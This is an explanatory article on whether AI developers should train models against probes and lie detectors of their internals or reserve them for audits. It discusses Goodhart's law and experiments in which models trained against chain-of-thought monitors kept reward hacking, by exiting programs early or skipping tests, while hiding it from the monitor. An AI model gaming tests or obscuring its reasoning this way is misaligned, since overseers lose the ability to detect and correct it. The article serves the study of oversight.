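# Training AI models on measures of their internals, or keeping those measures for evaluation

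## What is an internal measure, and where can it be used?

An internal measure is any score calculated from the numbers a large language model computes while processing text, rather than from the text it writes. Researchers can use some of these numbers to estimate whether an answer is deceptive, toxic or invented.

Suppose a company is about to train an assistant and has an internal measure that flags deceptive answers. The company could use the measure in training, by reducing the assistant's reward each time an answer is flagged, or keep it out of training and use it to audit the finished assistant. Training on the measure might make the assistant more honest, or it might produce an assistant that still deceives but is no longer flagged, in which case the measure would be unreliable for the audit too. Keeping the measure for the audit avoids this risk, but the company gives up a training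 signal that might have worked.

### Activations and probes

The internal numbers go by the name of activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article by the developer of the Claude models, describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that handle text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model carries a vector $h$, often several thousand numbers long, up through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, layer $\ell$ computes

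$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term then transforms the vector at each token separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the vector after the attention term is added. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it is a common place to measure a model's internals.

A probe is a small classifier that takes such a reading. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to the layers of image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which report a temperature at many places. They insisted that the probes never influence the network, a condition that anyone who puts a probe into training gives up. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

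$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, built a toxicity probe for Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. They had the model reply to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens to get one vector per layer, rescaled the vectors, and fitted a logistic regression for each of the 34 layers on 500 labelled replies. They kept the probe at layer 20, which did best on validation data, and used another 50 replies to set the threshold, the score above which the probe flags a reply.

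A lie detector is a probe whose labels are "deceptive" and "truthful". Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built theirs from the middle layer's residual stream at the last token of a response. They counted a response as deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicted it. This narrow definition matters because a probe learns the distinction used to label its training data.

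Sometimes the labels need not involve the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on models with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The experimenters took activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", subtracted those for the answer "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, apparently because the model's activations for the two kinds of input were already far apart.

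A probe that predicts a property well shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it. Nor does a probe's poor performance show that the information is missing. Barez and colleagues go further: they accept probes for detection and early triage, but consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety from probing results. An auditor who finds no flags therefore has some evidence about the model, but has not established that it is honest.

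### How good is a detector?

If 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, a probe might flag 80 of them at one threshold, along with 18 of the 900 honest responses. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases it catches, is then 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags by mistake, is 2%. With a lower threshold, the same probe might catch 95 deceptive responses and wrongly flag 90 honest ones, for a TPR of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%.

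AUC (also called AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly picked deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly picked honest one. If two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive response has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

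A probe with a high AUC can still be a weak detector, because AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a company runs the probe at one, usually a strict one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday chores such as returning a purchase, and fitted a probe to catch reports that contradicted the record of the agent's actions. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the false reports at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

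Strict thresholds are attractive because deception may be rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, the first threshold in the example above yields 80 correct flags and 1,998 false ones over 100,000 responses. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to choose low false positive rates for this reason and accept a lower TPR. The TPR of their own detector ranged from about 35% at the strictest setting to 99.8% at a setting that flagged a quarter of the truthful responses.

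### How companies train a model after pretraining

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It then goes through post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of good responses and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. The training algorithm lowers a loss, in this case the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the example text. To do this, it computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss fastest.

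Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The model writes a response, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau)}[R(\tau)],$$

the average reward $R$ over responses $\tau$ that the model with weights $\theta$ produces. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Either can diverge from what the designers wanted, and when a model collects high reward by a route they did not intend, researchers speak of reward hacking.

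To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually add a KL penalty, which holds its outputs close to those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$R(y,x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y|x)\big),$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the reference. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it costs about 0.07 of reward. A larger $\beta$ makes every departure more expensive.

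*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains the model on responses the current model has just written.

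Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a labeller preferred. Developers can turn such pairs into a reward model and then run GRPO or a similar algorithm against it. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right).$$

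The DPO loss falls as the preferred response $y^+$ becomes more likely compared with the rejected response $y^-$, with both probabilities measured relative to the reference model. DPO is off-policy because it uses only responses collected before training began. Cundy and Gleave point out that a model trained with DPO has little opportunity to explore. GRPO keeps sampling responses from the model during training, so it can reinforce ways of earning reward that appear in no dataset.

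### Where a measure can act

An audit of a finished model puts no training pressure on the model. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into a short text, in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company had also tested the tool on a model with a planted hidden motive. Auditors who had the tool but not the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

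A measure comes under pressure once somebody acts on its result. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages or versions of training, and they can release the one with the best probe score. The training algorithm never receives the score, but the choice still favours models that score well, including any that do so by luck. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026), a main attraction of lie detectors is that developers with a reliable one could act on its results in a loop, finding a failure, changing their post-training and trying again.

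Internal measures can also be used to filter training data, which brings them one step closer to the model. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had begun during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers built a probe direction from the difference between the activations for complying and refusing responses. They ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by their similarity to this direction, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training. Harmful responses fell by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics or instruction following. All the activations came from the model before DPO, so the training could not change the scores used to select its data.

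A measure can also help label preference data. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, cheap labellers tend to prefer lies they have not noticed, so responses flagged by the lie detector go to a more careful and more expensive labeller. The detector's mistakes therefore also affect the preference data used to train the model. Wehner and Fritz used toxicity scores instead of human labellers. Their model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the replies with the lowest and highest scores became the preferred and rejected replies for DPO.

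In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract the probe score $p(h)$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward $R$, as in the experiments of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, another FAR.AI project. With this reward penalty, the model earns $R - \lambda\, p(h)$. Suppose a deceptive response passes its task for a reward of 1 and gets a probe score of 0.9, while an honest failure earns 0 and scores 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the deceptive response still earns more, at 0.1 against −0.05. With $\lambda = 2$, it earns −0.8, less than the honest failure at −0.1. But a deceptive response that the probe misses, with a score of 0.05, would earn 0.9 at the same weight, more than either.

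The most direct route is a loss penalty, a term in the training loss that depends on the activations. Wehner and Fritz used

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\, p(h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. Gradients pass through the probe into the model, so training can work out exactly which change in the activations would lower the score. Their probe was frozen, meaning that its own weights stayed fixed. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, mentions two further variants in the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*: developers can retrain the probe at intervals on the changing model, or edit the activations themselves while training runs.

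This ranking is rough. Picking the best of ten thousand checkpoints could well push harder than a reward penalty with a tiny weight.

### Chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is text that anyone can read without special tools. It is part of the model's output, so a score based on reading it is not an internal measure. Activations exist for every token, including those in the chain of thought, but a person needs a probe or some other decoder to interpret them, and the decoder adds its own errors.

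An internal measure can indicate something that a model's written output does not. When Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, it found signs in 16% of cases that the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the model never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use. Anthropic got these figures using its autoencoders, which sometimes produce false details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

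Some researchers want to keep internal measures out of training and use them only to check the finished model, because a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Others, including Nanda, reply that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that only experiments can settle whether a model's internals are a worse proxy than its outputs.

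## Why might training on a measure spoil it as a check?

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of AI agents, quotes this remark as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the better-known wording about measures that become targets. For example, an employer can learn a fair amount about what a pupil knows from exam results, but rather less once schools have spent a year drilling pupils for the exam.

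David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can affect a probe. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone. A probe misjudges some answers by chance, so a developer who keeps only the lowest-scoring answers also keeps some that the probe scored too low. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the correlation held. A probe fitted to a model's activations before training may be of little use after training has changed those activations.

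Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a model trained on it then writes longer answers that are no better. Likewise, a lie detector could respond to something that merely accompanies lying, and training could remove that without stopping the lying.

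In adversarial Goodhart, somebody works against the measure. *Scaling Laws* (2022) describes its models as too weak for this to be expected, and cautions against extrapolating its results to stronger ones. Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that is trying to hide something, but the other kinds require only a flawed measure and a training algorithm that optimizes for it.

How much damage the pushing does depends on the size of the measure's worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the gap between a goal $G$ and a measure $M$, which one can write as an error $\xi$:

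$$M = G + \xi.$$

If very large errors in the measure are extremely rare, a very high score still tends to go with doing well on the goal. If the errors have a heavy tail, so that huge ones are uncommon but not negligible, the highest scores come mostly from errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

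*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and added a benign case. In this case, the correlation between measure and goal fades away among high scorers, but the goal keeps rising. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both following bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1. The correlation between score and goal is 0.89 across all candidates but only about 0.53 among the top-scoring 1%, although those candidates average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the goal. Selecting by the score has worked very well, but the score is now much less useful for distinguishing among the selected candidates.

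Their example of strong Goodhart pairs a modest goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. If one demands a score above $m$, the expected value of the goal shrinks roughly as

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

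In the benign case, training on a lie detector can make the model more honest and the detector less useful at the same time. People who argue about training on internals often confuse whether training made the model honest with whether the detector still works afterwards. The formulas are also limited, because they describe selecting high scorers from a fixed population, and a training algorithm changes the population.

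### Yudkowsky's warning and Mowshowitz's rule

The best-known application of this logic to model internals is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Losing the ability to detect such thoughts would matter because, according to another item on the list, an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive, in which case nobody can establish what it is up to from its behaviour alone.

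The warning that training on a measure can spoil it as a check is milder than its reputation. It includes the concession that some of the training pressure has the effect the developer wants, but no estimate of how much.

On 12 March 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a prohibition in a post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes its central passage. Mowshowitz argues that when researchers have a technique for analysing the method a model uses to produce an output, developers may train on the output, but never on the method or on what the technique reveals about it. Developers need the technique to learn that a model is misbehaving, and anyone who trains on it is, in his words, "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". His rule covers both activations and written reasoning,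 and OpenAI has experimental evidence supporting it for written reasoning.

Byrnes, who researches AI designs modelled on the brain, considers the argument entirely right for straightforward training of language models. He attributes the problem to a loop in which the measure reads the model's activations and training on that reading alters the weights that produce them. He thinks a system whose rewards could not directly reshape its beliefs would escape the most obvious form of the problem, but he adds a qualification that also applies to language models. If such a system sometimes deceives in a way that sets off the probe and occasionally in a way that does not, the undetected deception earns more reward and becomes more frequent, even if it first appeared only once, by chance.

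### Keeping one test in reserve

Machine learning researchers have long set aside some data that they never train on and use only for testing, to avoid fooling themselves about their results. Neel Nanda favours research on training with internals, but he says the strongest concern about it is that people hope to use interpretability as this kind of test set.

Bronson Schoen set out the argument in a comment on Nanda's essay, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes at length. If developers penalise a coding assistant for tampering with its software tests and then stop seeing it cheat, the assistant may have become honest, or it may be cheating in ways they do not notice. They can still check its chain of thought, which is further upstream in the process that produces the behaviour. If they have also trained on the chain of thought, they can check the activations, which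 are further upstream still. If they have trained on the activations too, and every flag disappears, they have no measure left to show whether the assistant is honest or its activations have become as misleading as its answers.

Schoen was replying to Nanda's point that all training pushes on some proxy for good behaviour, so a ban on training on internals in particular needs its own justification. The order of the checks provides one, because training on behaviour spoils one check but leaves the developer with others in reserve, while training on internals spoils the checks held in reserve.

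Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, which need not all fail together. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones might still work, and if every probe breaks, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sensibly concludes that being held out is a matter of degree. How much a held-out check helps depends on whether it goes wrong on the same models as the check used for training. Two linear probes fitted to the same layer and the same labelled lies, for example, give a developer little more than one probe does.

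Nanda also doubts that there is much to protect yet. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards developers' use of interpretability in pre-release audits as experimental. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Both can be right. Spoiling a check that barely works today does little harm, but a company that gets used to training on its checks will probably continue when a better one is developed.

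### Discarding models that fail, or training them to pass

A company that refuses to train on its detector still has to do something when a model fails. The obvious choice is to discard the model and train another by a different method. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) uses a small example to argue that this is less certain to spoil the detector than training on it, though it may look like a slower form of the same optimisation.

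A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise. In a simple example, a company has a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Its detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models trained by methods picked at random, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. If the company discards every model that fails, it has to train about 5.6 models for each one it keeps, since 180 in 1,000 pass.

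Suppose the company instead uses the detector in training. MacDermott assumes that the detector is easy to get around: for every misaligned model that fails, there is an equally misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes. Penalising failure would then tend to turn the first model into the second. If 90% of misaligned models end up passing this way, 810 misaligned models pass along with the 90 aligned ones, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is 10%, the same as before the test.

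MacDermott says the two results are not equally well supported. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule if one accepts the set-up, but the 10% is a guess about how the training algorithm would respond to the penalty.

An analogy in the same post illustrates the difference. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each will accept a correct translation of one sentence as proof. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence. The first person to pass Alice's test very likely speaks French, but the first to pass Bob's may have looked the sentence up, because the poster gave people a reason and an opportunity to prepare.

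The 50% depends heavily on the starting figures. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 2%. MacDermott accepts this, and notes that several independent detectors of moderate quality could together be as effective as one very good one. With two independent detectors as good as the one in the example, a model that passes both has a 90% probability of being aligned, though the company would have to train about 11 models for each one that passes both.

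### How much would training on the detector have to fix?

MacDermott's case against training assumes that it fixes nothing. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects this assumption as a general rule, and writes the comparison in terms of odds. With $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test",

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

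The first factor on the right measures how well the test separates good models from bad, and the second is the odds that training produces a good model. In MacDermott's example they are 9 and 1/9, so the product is 1, or even odds. Training on the test is likely to shrink the first factor, perhaps all the way to 1, where passing is no evidence that a model is good. But it may also raise the second. If it raises the second by a larger factor than it shrinks the first, a model that passes is more likely to be good than before, even if the test no longer separates good models from bad.

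How large would the improvement have to be? The following calculation is an extension of MacDermott's example made here, and does not appear in either post. Let $c$ be the fraction of models that would have been misaligned but that training on the detector makes aligned, and suppose that every model trained this way passes. The aligned share is then

$$0.1 + 0.9c,$$

which exceeds the 50% from discarding failures once $c$ is greater than about 0.44. If training on the detector corrects 30% of misaligned models, the share is 37% and the company should have kept the detector in reserve. If it corrects 60%, the share is 64% and training was the better choice.

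The same calculation with other starting figures gives very different thresholds.

| Models aligned before any check | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share after discarding failures | Models trained per pass | $c$ above which training does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% | 10.1 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
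| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 | 0.01 |

Training on an excellent detector is worthwhile only if it corrects nearly every misaligned model, because the detector would be so useful if kept for evaluation. A poor detector is of so little use for evaluation that almost any improvement from training on it justifies losing it as a check. This fits Nanda's doubts about present-day lie detectors fairly well, although training on a poor detector would probably also correct the fewest models.

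These thresholds assume that training on the detector never turns an aligned model into a misaligned one, that the reserved detector's error rates stay the same across attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the last. They also assume that an undetected misaligned model does equal harm whether the detector was used for training or held in reserve. Finally, they treat every model as simply aligned or misaligned, which real models are not. The pseudonymous writer williawa (2026) raised this last objection in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*, in response to a commenter who had proposed a very similar comparison. Williawa argued that a single model behaves well in some situations and badly in others, and that the question is how training shifts the mixture.

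The calculation also assumes that the company can pay for the discarded models. The Alignment Forum reply supposes that each training run costs $10 billion and that a company might tolerate discarding several. At the pass rate in the example, ten runs in a row would all fail about 14% of the time. If the company can afford only one run and will release the model whatever the detector shows, it gains nothing by keeping the detector out of training. The model would have a 10% chance of being aligned, compared with $0.1 + 0.9c$ if the detector were used in training, which is higher for any $c$ above zero.

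So the dispute comes down to $c$, for which nobody has a general theory. The argument for a high $c$ starts from the probe's accuracy. Williawa imagines 32 attempts at a task, of which a good probe flags 16 as reward hacking. Because the probe is good, nearly all of the 16 unflagged attempts are honest, so training reinforces nearly all honest responses. On this view, reward training mostly teaches the model not to hack, and only marginally teaches it to avoid the probe. Williawa does not extend the argument to a loss penalty, because gradients through the probe can lower its score by shifting the activations slightly, which is far easier to learn than different behaviour.

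The accuracy argument is strongest at the start of training. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, and a probe catches 96% of the hacks and never flags honest work. Reinforcing only the 520 unflagged attempts would reduce hacking from 50% to about 4%. But the remaining hacks are the 20 that the probe misses. If they earn more than honest attempts, and each further round of training doubles their odds, they make up 56% of attempts after five more rounds, and the probe flags none of them. Real training doesn't simply copy the reinforced attempts, though. Discouraging the hacks that a probe catches may also discourage similar ones that it misses, and $c$ depends largely on how much this happens.

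Timing may also matter. The Alignment Forum reply suggests that a model early in training may be too weak to get around a test, so pressure at that stage shapes its values before they become fixed. The same pressure on a capable model whose values are already fixed might only teach it to fake good results. A badly chosen test can even favour misaligned models. In the reply's example, a test favours models that admit to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with some small faults would admit them and score worse, while a misaligned one could pass by admitting nothing.

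MacDermott's assumption about near neighbours does not determine the value of $c$ either. Whether training moves a model to a nearby one that passes depends on everything else in the loss, as noted in the reply. One unit of penalty changes little if the rest of the loss is ten units lower for the failing model, but it could be enough if the rest of the loss is equal for both models.

### How a held-out check wears out

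MacDermott's 50% figure applies to a company that picks its methods at random and learns nothing from its failures. Real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and they usually want the best score they can get rather than a bare pass. MacDermott acknowledges this and accepts that developers can overfit to a validation measure, but considers it a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective.

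Developers can optimise against a lie detector over repeated rounds of training without ever putting it into a loss or a reward. When a model fails the detector, they read the flagged answers, change the training data and try again, keeping the changes that reduce the number of flags. Some of those changes reduce lying and others reduce only the flags, and the developers cannot use the detector to distinguish the two. Suppose that in MacDermott's example this process raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%. The probability that a passing model is aligned then falls from 50% to 25%. If the misaligned pass rate rises to 50%, the probability falls to 17%.

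Information about a detector leaks slowly when developers use it only to pass or fail trained models. Each result gives the developers at most one bit per model, whereas a penalty in the loss gives the training algorithm one number for every weight at every step. Rejecting ten models therefore weakens a detector far less than one training run with the detector in the loss. Conscientious developers would want to study individual flags, but this leaks information faster than seeing only the overall result.

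A second weakness remains even if nobody learns from the failures. MacDermott treats the attempts as independent, which the Alignment Forum reply calls very unrealistic: the same small community thinks up all the methods, and two runs may differ only in a few settings. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every method works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But one that passes on the second attempt, after one failure, has only a 10% chance, and one that passes on the third has about a 1% chance. The failures are evidence that alignment is hard, and a company that keeps going until something passes ignores that evidence. Commenters on MacDermott's post also raised the correlation problem, and one answer was that testing helps when some ideas work and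 others do not. A company does not know beforehand whether that is its situation, so it should at least publish how many models it discarded along with the one that passed.

A comment under williawa's essay describes a more careful loop. Developers monitor an internal measure of reward hacking during training but leave it out of the reward. When the measure rises, they stop, find and repair the tasks that the model has learned to exploit, and restart from a point before the hacking began. Training never rewards the model for avoiding the measure, so a hack that the measure misses can survive only by luck. After many repairs, though, any remaining hacking will be the kind that the measure misses.

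A company can make a detector less reliable without training on it, by training on something similar. According to the Alignment Forum reply, even an ordinary training objective may include something close to a test, for instance if the training data contain demonstrations of it. Keeping a probe out of training therefore protects it only if nothing in training closely resembles it.

Another commenter on williawa's essay, who credits the point to Herbie Bradley, concludes that every held-out check eventually becomes almost no use as a check, because developers learn all the tricks that get a model past it, and at that point they may as well train on it. How long that takes depends on how hard the detector is to fool. According to Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a robust detector is more useful both for iterating on a training method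 and for training against directly. Developers would have to measure that robustness under training pressure, since accuracy on a model that hasn't been under such pressure does not reveal it.

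## What happened when models were trained against monitors of their written reasoning?

The experiment people cite most often to support a strict rule against training on internal measures was about written reasoning, which is text. OpenAI published it on 10 March 2025. Two days later, Mowshowitz published his post on the "most forbidden technique", with the OpenAI result as its main evidence. The result matters because OpenAI used a frontier model in its own training environments, whereas most experiments on probes use small open models.

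### OpenAI's coding experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it earned reward if its code passed a set of automatic tests. During training, the model found two reward hacks that worked on a wide range of tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. The model often stated its plan outright in its chain of thought, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

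The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to flag hacks in the transcripts. It caught 60% of them when given only the monitored model's actions, and 95% when also given the chain of thought.

The researchers then used this monitor in training, giving flagged attempts a lower reward. With a small amount of training, the penalty worked as intended, and the model hacked less and solved more tasks properly. With much more training, the model still hacked at a substantial rate, though less than a comparison model trained without the penalty. Its chain of thought no longer revealed the hacks, and the monitor missed most of them. The same monitor still caught nearly all of the comparison model's hacks, so it missed the others because the penalty had changed what the model wrote, not because the monitor had become worse.

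The model's behaviour therefore improved somewhat, while the monitor lost most of its value. In an invented example, the penalty cuts hacking from 50% of attempts to 30%, the share of hacks the monitor catches falls from 95% to 5%, and the monitor never flags honest work. The chance that an unflagged attempt is a hack then rises from about 5% to 29%. Flags fall from 47.5% of attempts to 1.5%, so a developer who looked only at them would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

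This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Hacks that came with uninformative reasoning kept their reward, so training made them more common. In later experiments on a small open model, the change carried over to tasks outside the training set, so a developer cannot assume that it will be limited to the tasks where the penalty was applied.

The hacks in OpenAI's experiment were also easy to carry out. Ending a program early takes one line of code, which a model can write without planning it in words first. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a transformer has to use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently long problems, because it can do only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers. A scheme with many steps might therefore leave traces in the text even under a penalty. Baker and colleagues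 did not show whether this happens, so their result is best read as evidence about misbehaviour that needs little thought.

"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" recommends leaving the chain of thought unpenalised and accepting some reward hacking that a penalty might have removed. The paper calls this a "monitorability tax".

### Google's accidental test

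In October 2026, Google reported a similar result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Despite the title, the run was not part of any production model's training.

The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model took the shortcut without mentioning it, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

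The 11.2% and the 36.4% are shares of all reward hacks, not of all answers, so they do not measure how often the model hacked. The 61% and the 26% are changes relative to the start of training. If the number of hacks grew in line with the hack-like features, for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been about 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

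On that estimate, open hacks fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall was in wording, not in the number of open hacks. If open hacks had fallen by 61% and still made up 63.6% of all hacks, the total would have dropped by nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with solutions that looked more like hacks than before. The model probably still mentioned most of its hacks, but at less length or in less telling words.

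In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it compares only two runs. The damage was also smaller than in OpenAI's experiment. The model still openly mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so a monitor reading the text would have had evidence to find in most cases.

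### Accidents that left no clear trace

OpenAI made the same mistake as Google. It found that graders had scored chains of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. But OpenAI said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and that it would still expect monitorability to fall under enough training pressure on the reasoning.

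Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review also reports that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of those models' reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats such an accident as harmful in itself, because it leaves people less confident that the model's reasoning shows what it intends.

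The accidents may have turned out differently because the graders judged different things. A grader that can see the reasoning puts little pressure on it if the score depends mostly on the answer. In Google's run, the penalty was for shortcuts, and a model that wrote about taking one gave the grader evidence for the penalty.

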